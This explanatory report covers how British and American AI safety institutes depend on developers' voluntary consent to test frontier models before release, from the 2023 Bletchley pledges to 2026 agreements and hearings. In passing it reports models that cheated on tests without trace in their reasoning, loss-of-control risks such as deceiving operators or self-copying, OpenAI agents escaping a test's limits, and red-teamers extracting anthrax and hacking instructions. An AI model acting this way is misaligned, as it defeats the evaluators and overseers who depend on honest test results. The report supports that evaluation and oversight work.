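# How AI safety institutes depend on developers' consent to test models before release

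## What the institutes test and what access they need

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies what advanced AI models can do and how well their safeguards work. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada and several other countries followed. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before the public can use them. Developers, the companies that train frontier models, give the institutes this pre-deployment access. Developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

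Developers grant the institutes access under voluntary agreements and can stop doing so without breaking any law. The British government "has not committed to replacing" that arrangement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (August 2026).

### Two testing bodies without a regulator's powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI and once led the governance team at OpenAI.

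CAISI is much smaller, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered federal agencies that September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

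UK AISI and CAISI both look for abilities that would help someone break into computer networks or make biological or chemical weapons. UK AISI also tests for loss of control, in which people could no longer constrain a system because it deceives its operators, copies itself to other machines or works around attempts to stop it. CAISI's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists risks "such as" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does not name loss of control, though "such as" leaves room for it, and CAISI does look for hidden malicious behaviour in the models of foreign adversaries.

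Neither institute is a regulator in the strict sense, because neither can license a product, keep it off the market or fine its maker. The UK institute's evaluations are not a pass/fail test. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document, states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not label any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

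CAISI's position is much the same. NIST assigns it work on guidelines, voluntary standards, voluntary agreements and evaluations, but gives it no rules to enforce. NIST also tasks it with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump specified that the section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

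UK AISI can tell a developer, and sometimes the public, what it found when it tested a model, but it can't fail the model as a school examiner can fail a candidate. People often talk about the institutes as though they had more power than that. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) likened UK AISI's staff to weapons inspectors, and in the same article Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

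### One test, from the offer to the report

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes in detail how a pre-deployment test runs. The institute was piloting the procedure at the time and called parts of it an "ideal end state", so actual tests may differ.

Institute staff do much of the work before a developer offers them a model. They write the tests, run them on models already on the market to get a baseline, and draft the report, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. They prepare early because a release may be days away when the model arrives, which leaves no time to argue over method. Once a developer offers a model, the institute gives the company and the exercise separate code names and tells only named members of staff about the exercise.

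UK AISI asks developers for the version of the model that the public will get and for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to turn the surrounding filters on and off. American testers also use safeguards-reduced versions, which have some refusals or filters removed. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that developers "frequently" supply them. UK AISI staff also ask to talk regularly with the developer's own testers and to see their results, so that they can calibrate their own.

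Testing proceeds in tiers:

- The lightest tier is automated. The model answers sets of questions, which a second model grades against experts' marking schemes, and it works through practical tasks such as finding a hidden file on a target computer. The runs take a few days; with checking and reporting, the whole process takes one to two weeks.
- If the scores show a worrying rise over earlier models, staff move to manual work, devising new attacks and reading individual transcripts. These tests take one to two weeks.
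- A large jump calls for full red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model as an adversary would, and perhaps for a study of whether people with the model do better at a task than people without it. Such tests can take several weeks.

The developer's timetable may leave time for only the lightest tier. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations by outside testers. On paper, the American order of June 2026 offers a similar period before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, but its 30 days are a maximum. The White House finalised the framework behind the order in August but had not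 released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Institutes can gain time by testing an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one. But nobody has settled how similar the two must be, and a model can change considerably in its last weeks of development.

Institutes give developers feedback before release if there is enough time. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Each side withholds some information from the other. UK AISI seeks guarantees that the developer will not log its prompts, and it avoids revealing its full method, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass the tests, even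 by accident.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Some of the findings become public, but much stays private. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, and the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* include joint British and American reports from late 2024 on unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer may also describe the outside tests in its system card, the report it publishes on a model's capabilities, risks and tests. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute also uses its findings in its dealings with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and by that autumn it had stopped publishing its research.

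### Six kinds of access

How much a tester can conclude depends on how much access the developer grants. Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model itself into three levels. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it, and white-box access gives a full view of those workings. The table divides these levels further and gives, for each kind of access, a conclusion that a tester cannot reach without it.

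| Kind of access | What the tester gets | A conclusion that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Prompts in and answers out, with every safeguard on | Whether the safeguards the public will meet hold against a determined attacker |
| Safeguards-reduced version | The same, without some refusals or filters | How much the model could help an attacker who got past those safeguards |
| Reasoning traces | The working text a model generates on its way to an answer | Whether a poor score came with written reasoning about refusing or holding back |
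| Fine-tuning | Further training of the model on the tester's own data | Whether a safeguard survives a user who retrains the model |
| Weights and internal states | The numerical parameters of the model and the signals that pass through it | Whether internal patterns associated with lying accompany an innocent-looking answer |
| Internal documents | The developer's test reports, training records and safeguard designs | Whether the outside results agree with the developer's own |

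Testers can show that a safeguard fails using only the ordinary interface. The New York Times watched a UK AISI team send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. If the attack had failed, the team would not have known whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguards had hidden it. The safeguards-reduced version is meant to help testers tell these cases apart. Even with that version, they can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

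Testers cannot rely on reasoning traces alone to detect cheating, in which a model completes a task by exploiting the test instead of solving the problem. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating had cheated, often with no reasoning about it in the trace. Testers who relied only on the traces would have missed much of the cheating, but testers without access to them could not have discovered that this reasoning was missing.

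Fine-tuning a model can show that a safeguard is weaker than it first appeared. One safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. UK AISI tested this in models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The institute could run that experiment freely because the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. It would need the developer's cooperation to do the same with a closed model.

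Accounts conflict on how much access institutes get to developers' internal documents. UK AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are made. Both could be true if the access covers safeguards and test methods but not training. Outsiders cannot tell how far it extends. Developers sometimes offer a statement instead of the documents. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR, a private testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

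Developers have security reasons to limit testers' access. A tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can work out parts of its design, and full access to its internal states might allow someone to reconstruct the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven such risks, including theft of the model and stolen login details. Google supported the work, which considered only private testers, but a leak from a government office would do a developer the same damage. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions common in other industries would contain most of the danger. For example, tests can run on the developer's own servers or premises, and testers' accounts can expire automatically.

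The terms for levels of access are not yet settled. Hurel and colleagues use the three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, but they put raw reasoning traces on the middle level, while the original scheme counts them as black-box access. If an institute reports "black-box access", readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether it had the traces.

### What the developer decides

When access rests on consent, the developer controls five things:

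- Whether the institute gets the model at all. In 2023 the British government could say only that companies had pledged access to the institute's predecessor and that it "will seek" the same for the institute.
- When the test starts, and so whether the institute sees an early snapshot or something close to the finished product.
- How long it lasts, which settles how many of the tiers are possible.
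- Which version arrives, and with which of the tools and documents in the table.
- What the institute may publish, through the confidentiality terms that come with access. Governments also withhold findings for national security reasons of their own, so an unpublished result does not by itself point to a developer's veto.

The institutes don't need permission to test an open-weight model, and in the summer of 2026 CAISI assessed one from the Chinese company Z.ai after its release. Once a closed model is on sale, they can use it as any customer would, but the safeguards stay on and usage caps may leave too few runs for a statistically sound result. Developers' consent therefore matters most for testing closed models before release and for any access beyond what customers get.

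Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. It can happen without bribery or bad faith, because officials who depend on firms for information, staff or goodwill can come to share the firms' view of what is reasonable. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, but they depend on the firms whose products they test. Does that dependence pressure them to be agreeable in what they ask for, test or publish, to keep their access?

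## The British institute's access from 2023 to 2026

That pressure would be weaker if developers had made binding commitments to share their models, because officials could then hold them to it. British ministers have said since 2023 that developers agreed to early access, but the published texts contain much less than that. What developers later shared varied by company and model.

### What developers promised in 2023

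The first promise of access came in June 2023, before the institute existed. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. A new £100 million government taskforce, the forerunner of the institute, would partly fund British researchers' work on the models. Tech Monitor, which first published Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, asked the three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating, but it gave no details.

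On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where he launched the institute. The government published several accounts of what companies agreed to on the second day, some worded much more strongly than others.

The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's summary of the session on testing, has the most cautious wording and is the text that names the companies. They were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They and the governments present "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models for serious risks. No company committed to provide a model to any institute or by any date. The closest they came was a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders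 test frontier models, but this applied to models "developed within their countries", and most of the companies listed were American. A reservation at the end preserves other governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model is used.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release and welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The UK Government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), used the weaker word "plan". In that release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both welcomed the institute, but neither mentioned giving it models. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the same release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful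 without more accountability".

Later accounts disagree about who promised what. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to pre-release access before the summit. TIME dated the first deals to June 2023 and reported that nine companies agreed at the summit to share their models. The chair's summary lists nine companies, if Google and Google DeepMind count as one, but it contains no agreement to share models.

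Most plausibly, several companies told the government in private that it could test their models early, and nobody settled which models, when or for how long. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted in a post quoted by China Daily in February 2024 that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". When reporters asked the companies about this that spring, those that commented explained why early testing was difficult or unwelcome, but did not deny having agreed to it. Such an understanding gave the institute a moral claim on developers, but no specific terms to cite as a release date approached.

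### Missed releases and first joint tests in 2024

Tensions between the companies and the institute emerged within three months of the summit. According to the Financial Times report that China Daily relayed, people close to the companies said the institute's tests did not legally require the companies to change or delay a product, and urged the institute to work faster. A government spokesperson responded that testing was already under way and welcomed "ongoing access to the most capable AI models".

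In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give the institute their models before release. Only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, summarised the findings and the labs' explanations in its *AI Safety Newsletter*. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Sources at other labs worried that testing could leak trade secrets or delay releases.

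Better procedures could answer Clark's objection, and the institute was working on them. The worries about secrets and delay are harder to settle, because they arise with every release and the developer is the one harmed by a leak or a delay. The Bletchley text gave Meta's argument some support, since in it governments took responsibility for models developed in their own countries. But it also left room for governments to protect their citizens from models developed elsewhere, and the United States had by then agreed to work with Britain on testing.

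The newsletter's writers took the episode as a strong sign that companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. Some readers doubted that the companies had made a commitment at all. One suspected that the supposed agreement was only the Bletchley session on testing, and another replied that the companies would surely have said so when reporters asked. The writers revised their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. The claim that the companies broke a promise therefore rests mainly on Sunak's description of it.

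In May 2024 the institute published its first technical results, which it announced in its *Fourth progress report*. The results came from tests that staff had run in April on models that were already public. That fits Politico's account, although the institute may have run other tests that it did not publish. By then it had more than 30 technical researchers and was about to open an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

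Access improved in the second half of the year without any change in the law. The British and American institutes jointly tested unreleased models in these months, and Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the test of Anthropic's model among the first real signs of collaboration between such bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three companies that Politico had criticised, were sharing models before release within about eight months of that criticism. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* cited officials who said the institute had tested 16 models in its first year, including OpenAI's. The government still planned an AI bill then, which it later postponed, and MLex's headline referred to the institute's coming "statutory powers". Hersey already saw "an apparent lean" away from compulsory testing.

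### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the count of models in 2025

The government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reported that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change" but spoke of a "renewed focus" on people who would use AI against British institutions. At the same time, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute was testing.

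The next dispute concerned Google DeepMind, the one developer that Politico had credited with sharing models early. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests. In an open letter on 29 August, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating commitments it had signed at a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

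A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had shared the model with the institute and with private testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the company acknowledged that the institute had received it only after the release.

The lawmakers had a stronger case about the missing documents than about the late access. In the 2024 commitments, Google and the other signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and their risk assessments, which a company can do without giving a government tester anything before release. How the late access became public matters more for the institute's independence. Google released the model in March, and the public learned in August, from the company, that the institute had not seen it beforehand. The institute may have kept quiet to stay on good terms with Google, or because of confidentiality terms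 or a general policy of not discussing access.

The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2025), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 28 October, that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. He described the work as "voluntary collaboration" with developers. He had been asked whether the government would assess how compulsory pre-deployment testing might affect the risk to the public, but his reply contained no such assessment.

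If officials counted the same way both times, the institute tested roughly as many models in its second year as in its first. But the total includes tests from both before and after release. Most of them could have been on models already available to any customer, so the total is weak evidence of how often developers granted access before release.

### What the minister told Parliament in 2026

The government was asked in a parliamentary question of 2 January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. According to the question, Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered on 14 January that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing or can use, because of "commercial and security sensitivities", but that the institute would publish results where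 it could.

Some of that secrecy is reasonable. A company may not want rivals to know that a new model is nearly ready, for example. But the question was about models already on the market, where that reason is much weaker. The refusal also meant that any company that had not cooperated did not have to explain why.

In February Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, objected that Britain has no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines. Narayan thought the internet was a better comparison than medicine. He said British regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the institute assesses models beforehand and helps developers reduce the risks. When Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system, Narayan gave the example of a set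 of legal conditions on automated decision-making.

Narayan gave more detail on 8 July, in evidence to MPs for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that the institute could not force companies to hand over models and wrongly concluded that it was "not testing any of these models". Narayan told him that it had pre-deployment access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Maynard asked whether this covered all of their models or only some. Narayan said he did not know about the first generation, but of the recent models, "we have evaluated all the core frontier models".

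Narayan's statement was the fullest a minister had made about the institute's access, and it marked a real change from spring 2024. But Narayan did not say which models count as "core", and a model can be tested without being tested thoroughly. Maynard raised that point next, saying that the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short.

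Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate these models. He pointed to the developers' own published reports and offered to send the committee further detail. Later in the session, he said that Britain gets "a first look at the models well before deployment". That is hard to reconcile with a shortened testing period for Anthropic's newest models, or with the week or less that the institute had to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Narayan also called Britain's access "very tenuous". He argued that the institute's expertise had secured this access, and that any switch to a legal power should be judged by whether it would work better.

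He mentioned neither Meta nor xAI, although both had taken part in the Bletchley session and been named in the January question. His answers in January and July don't show whether either company has ever given the institute a model before release. In Parliament that October, MPs questioned representatives of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not xAI, about how they work with the institute.

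### Parliament's trouble reaching the institute

Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer and reorganised the government. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the institute had been since 2023, and split its responsibilities among three departments. The UK Government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* records that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The AI Security Institute now lists the Cabinet Office as its parent department.

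Responsibility for the institute lies with a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The same office houses an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, but it still shares an office with officials whose job is to promote AI.

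MPs meanwhile had difficulty arranging a meeting with the institute. The Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting in July and had no confirmation until early September, when the institute proposed a date during the party conference recess. Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, complained on 7 September to Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026). He asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September.

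The letter is evidence of slow administration, perhaps partly due to a change of department over the summer. It is not evidence that the institute was protecting developers. But much of the institute's work stays private, so committee hearings are one of the few ways outsiders can ask what it requested from a company and did not get.

The science committee's chair also wrote to Narayan on 4 September, asking for an update after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

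Byrne's committee, renamed to match the reorganised department, held its hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic first explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of the four developers spoke next, followed by the institute and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

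### What the government has decided since September 2026

By then the institute's access was in doubt. Byrne had said at the July hearing that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models. On 12 October, Narayan told the Commons in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that ministers had spent recent weeks working with developers and the American government "to retain access" for the institute. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan said institute staff were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not say whether the Gemini test had begun before the model's release.

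The ministers' diplomatic effort to keep the institute's access suggests that this access was not secure. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute had been "highly effective" but that its operating model "has been under threat".

The government has nevertheless been slow to legislate. In early September it declined to support a backbench bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but said it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He went a little further in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building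 a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

The bill Narayan had in mind was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and sets security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. In his Commons statement he said the government was considering how to strengthen it against AI-driven attacks and loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses. He also announced plans for responding to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The government could learn more about failures from these measures, but none of them would require a developer to let the institute test a model before release.

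In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the British framework and listed the lack of statutory powers for model access second. The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" and credited voluntary cooperation with making it possible. But they wrote that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. A right of access would solve only the first of these problems, and the committee listed the missing power to restrict or halt a release as a separate gap.

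Eleven days later the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a letter about the pace of AI development, which he published on 30 November. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

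That warning suggests the institute does not avoid all unwelcome conclusions. Still, warning about the whole industry puts its access at less risk than criticising one company's model would. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham told MPs that people in the labs had themselves been saying that governments needed to intervene.

Burnham set out four principles at that hearing as a basis for international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, and he suggested the experts might work inside the labs. Byrne asked whether the companies would agree to this, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. In reply, Burnham referred to his conversations with the companies and did not mention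 compelling them.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for projects including frontier AI testing and cyber defence. The government will amend the cyber security bill, but only to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) uses the language of consent for access to models, saying that Burnham "has asked" companies to be transparent and "is offering" them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation.

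## The American institute's access from 2023 to 2026

The American institute has had signed agreements with named developers since August 2024. These agreements are firmer than the speeches and summaries from Bletchley, but they too are voluntary, and NIST has disclosed little about their terms. Since June 2026 the institute has had to share the work with the security agencies, which have their own testing scheme.

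### From pledges to signed agreements

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised President Joe Biden's White House to have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. They did not promise to give a government tester access, and the United States did not yet have one. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report test results to the government. In November, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

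Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up in early 2024 to work with the institute on guidelines and standards, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not. ABC News describes the commitments of the Biden years as a promise to share "details" with the institute, which a company can do without letting anyone test its models, and to follow official guidelines on testing and transparency reports.

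OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement in August 2024 to give the institute access to their models. Under the best-known term, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the institute would get each company's "major new models" both "prior to and following their public release". British ministers never got such a commitment in writing from the Bletchley companies. The quoted term does not specify which models are "major", how many days before release the institute gets them, or whether it gets a version with reduced safeguards. A developer could comply with this wording by giving testers access through an ordinary interface the day before a launch.

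The full agreements may be more specific, but outsiders can't check, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The agreements also didn't cover any other frontier developer. Still, the two companies went well beyond the minimum that autumn by giving the American and British institutes unreleased models to test jointly.

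### The change from AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived, but for some months it was unclear whether the institute itself would survive. The American delegation to an AI summit in Paris did not include the institute, and in February staff and supporters feared that layoffs at NIST would gut it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that abolishing the institute would "do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

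The administration kept the institute but renamed it. In late May 2025, officials were considering "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", and an early draft of the announcement gave the institute largely the same duties as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a name without "Safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

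Lutnick presented this as a break with the past. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, complaining that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the institute had never had the power to limit anyone, and under the new list of duties its main work was still making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for dangerous abilities. FedScoop, a government technology news site, judged the primary role "more or less the same".

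Lutnick changed the purpose of the work. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable" risks, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and both "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. It also became the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. That role gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers even if it never needs access to another of their models. So if CAISI turns out to be lenient with companies, its reliance on their consent will be only one possible explanation.

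The department also specified that CAISI would lead "unclassified" evaluations. That word mattered little in 2025, but a year later it separated CAISI's work from that of the intelligence agencies.

Sometime after the institute was renamed, officials renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST disclosed this only in May 2026, saying that the new versions reflected Lutnick's directions to CAISI and the AI Action Plan, the administration's national strategy for AI. It did not say what had changed, so CAISI may have gained access or given some up. The renegotiation shows that the government, and not just developers, can reopen these agreements and alter their terms when its priorities change.

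### The agreements of 5 May 2026

In April the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired that person within days, ABC News reported. The administration's intended choice was a former Anthropic researcher, according to Mitchell's article. Chris Fall took over the same month.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers it had agreements with to five. MeriTalk, a trade publication, identifies the two earlier signatories as OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI's signature was the most notable, since Musk's companies had stayed out of the institute's earlier work on standards. The announcement did not mention Meta.

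According to NIST, the new agreements let CAISI test models before release, assess them again afterwards, and do research with the companies. Staff from other parts of the government may join the tests. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes to discuss AI and national security.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where government testers can use questions based on secret information, for instance about weapons, that they could not safely type into a company's ordinary servers. But classified results are hard to publish, and people without clearance can't check them.

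NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, but this does not establish that the agreements require them to. If the agreements don't, a developer could withhold that version of one awkward model without breaching its agreement.

The figure of more than 40 completed evaluations needs the same caution as the British count. NIST gave it just after describing tests both before and after release, and did not say how many were of each kind. It did say that some of the models were state-of-the-art and still unreleased in May, so developers had let CAISI test at least a few models before release.

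NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and help the government understand what AI can do and how American models compare with foreign ones. As NIST describes them, the agreements add no power to approve, delay or block a release.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a "sharp change" for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The immediate cause was probably Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials in April. Anthropic confirmed it was discussing the model with the government, according to MeriTalk.

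### Executive Order 14409

Meanwhile, the White House was preparing an executive order to create a separate arrangement for models with strong hacking abilities. Trump postponed signing it in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A draft from that month would have given the government 90 days to review a model. Officials withdrew the draft because they feared that such a long review would hold American companies back against China, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), a news item that cites the Council on Foreign Relations. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which limited the review to 30 days.

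The order's section on frontier models, as printed in the Federal Register, sets up a procedure with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They had 60 days to do this, until 1 August.
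2. The director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.
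4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals, before attackers can use the model.

The 30 days therefore end when selected companies get the model, and the public may wait longer. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the order does not expressly state what the 30 days are for, though press reports suggested that officials would look for vulnerabilities and deal with them. The order also does not specify what happens if they find something serious on the last day. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* adds that "trusted partner" has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess who is eligible, and recommends that NIST publish some.

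Commentators disagreed about how voluntary the procedure is. The order instructs only government agencies and does not require developers to hand over unreleased models for the NSA's benchmark, so before release the NSA depends on consent much as CAISI does. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies could decline to give early access but that "there's no opting-out of the NSA oversight", because the order requires the agency to run its benchmark regardless. That is right only about models on the market, which the NSA can test as any customer could.

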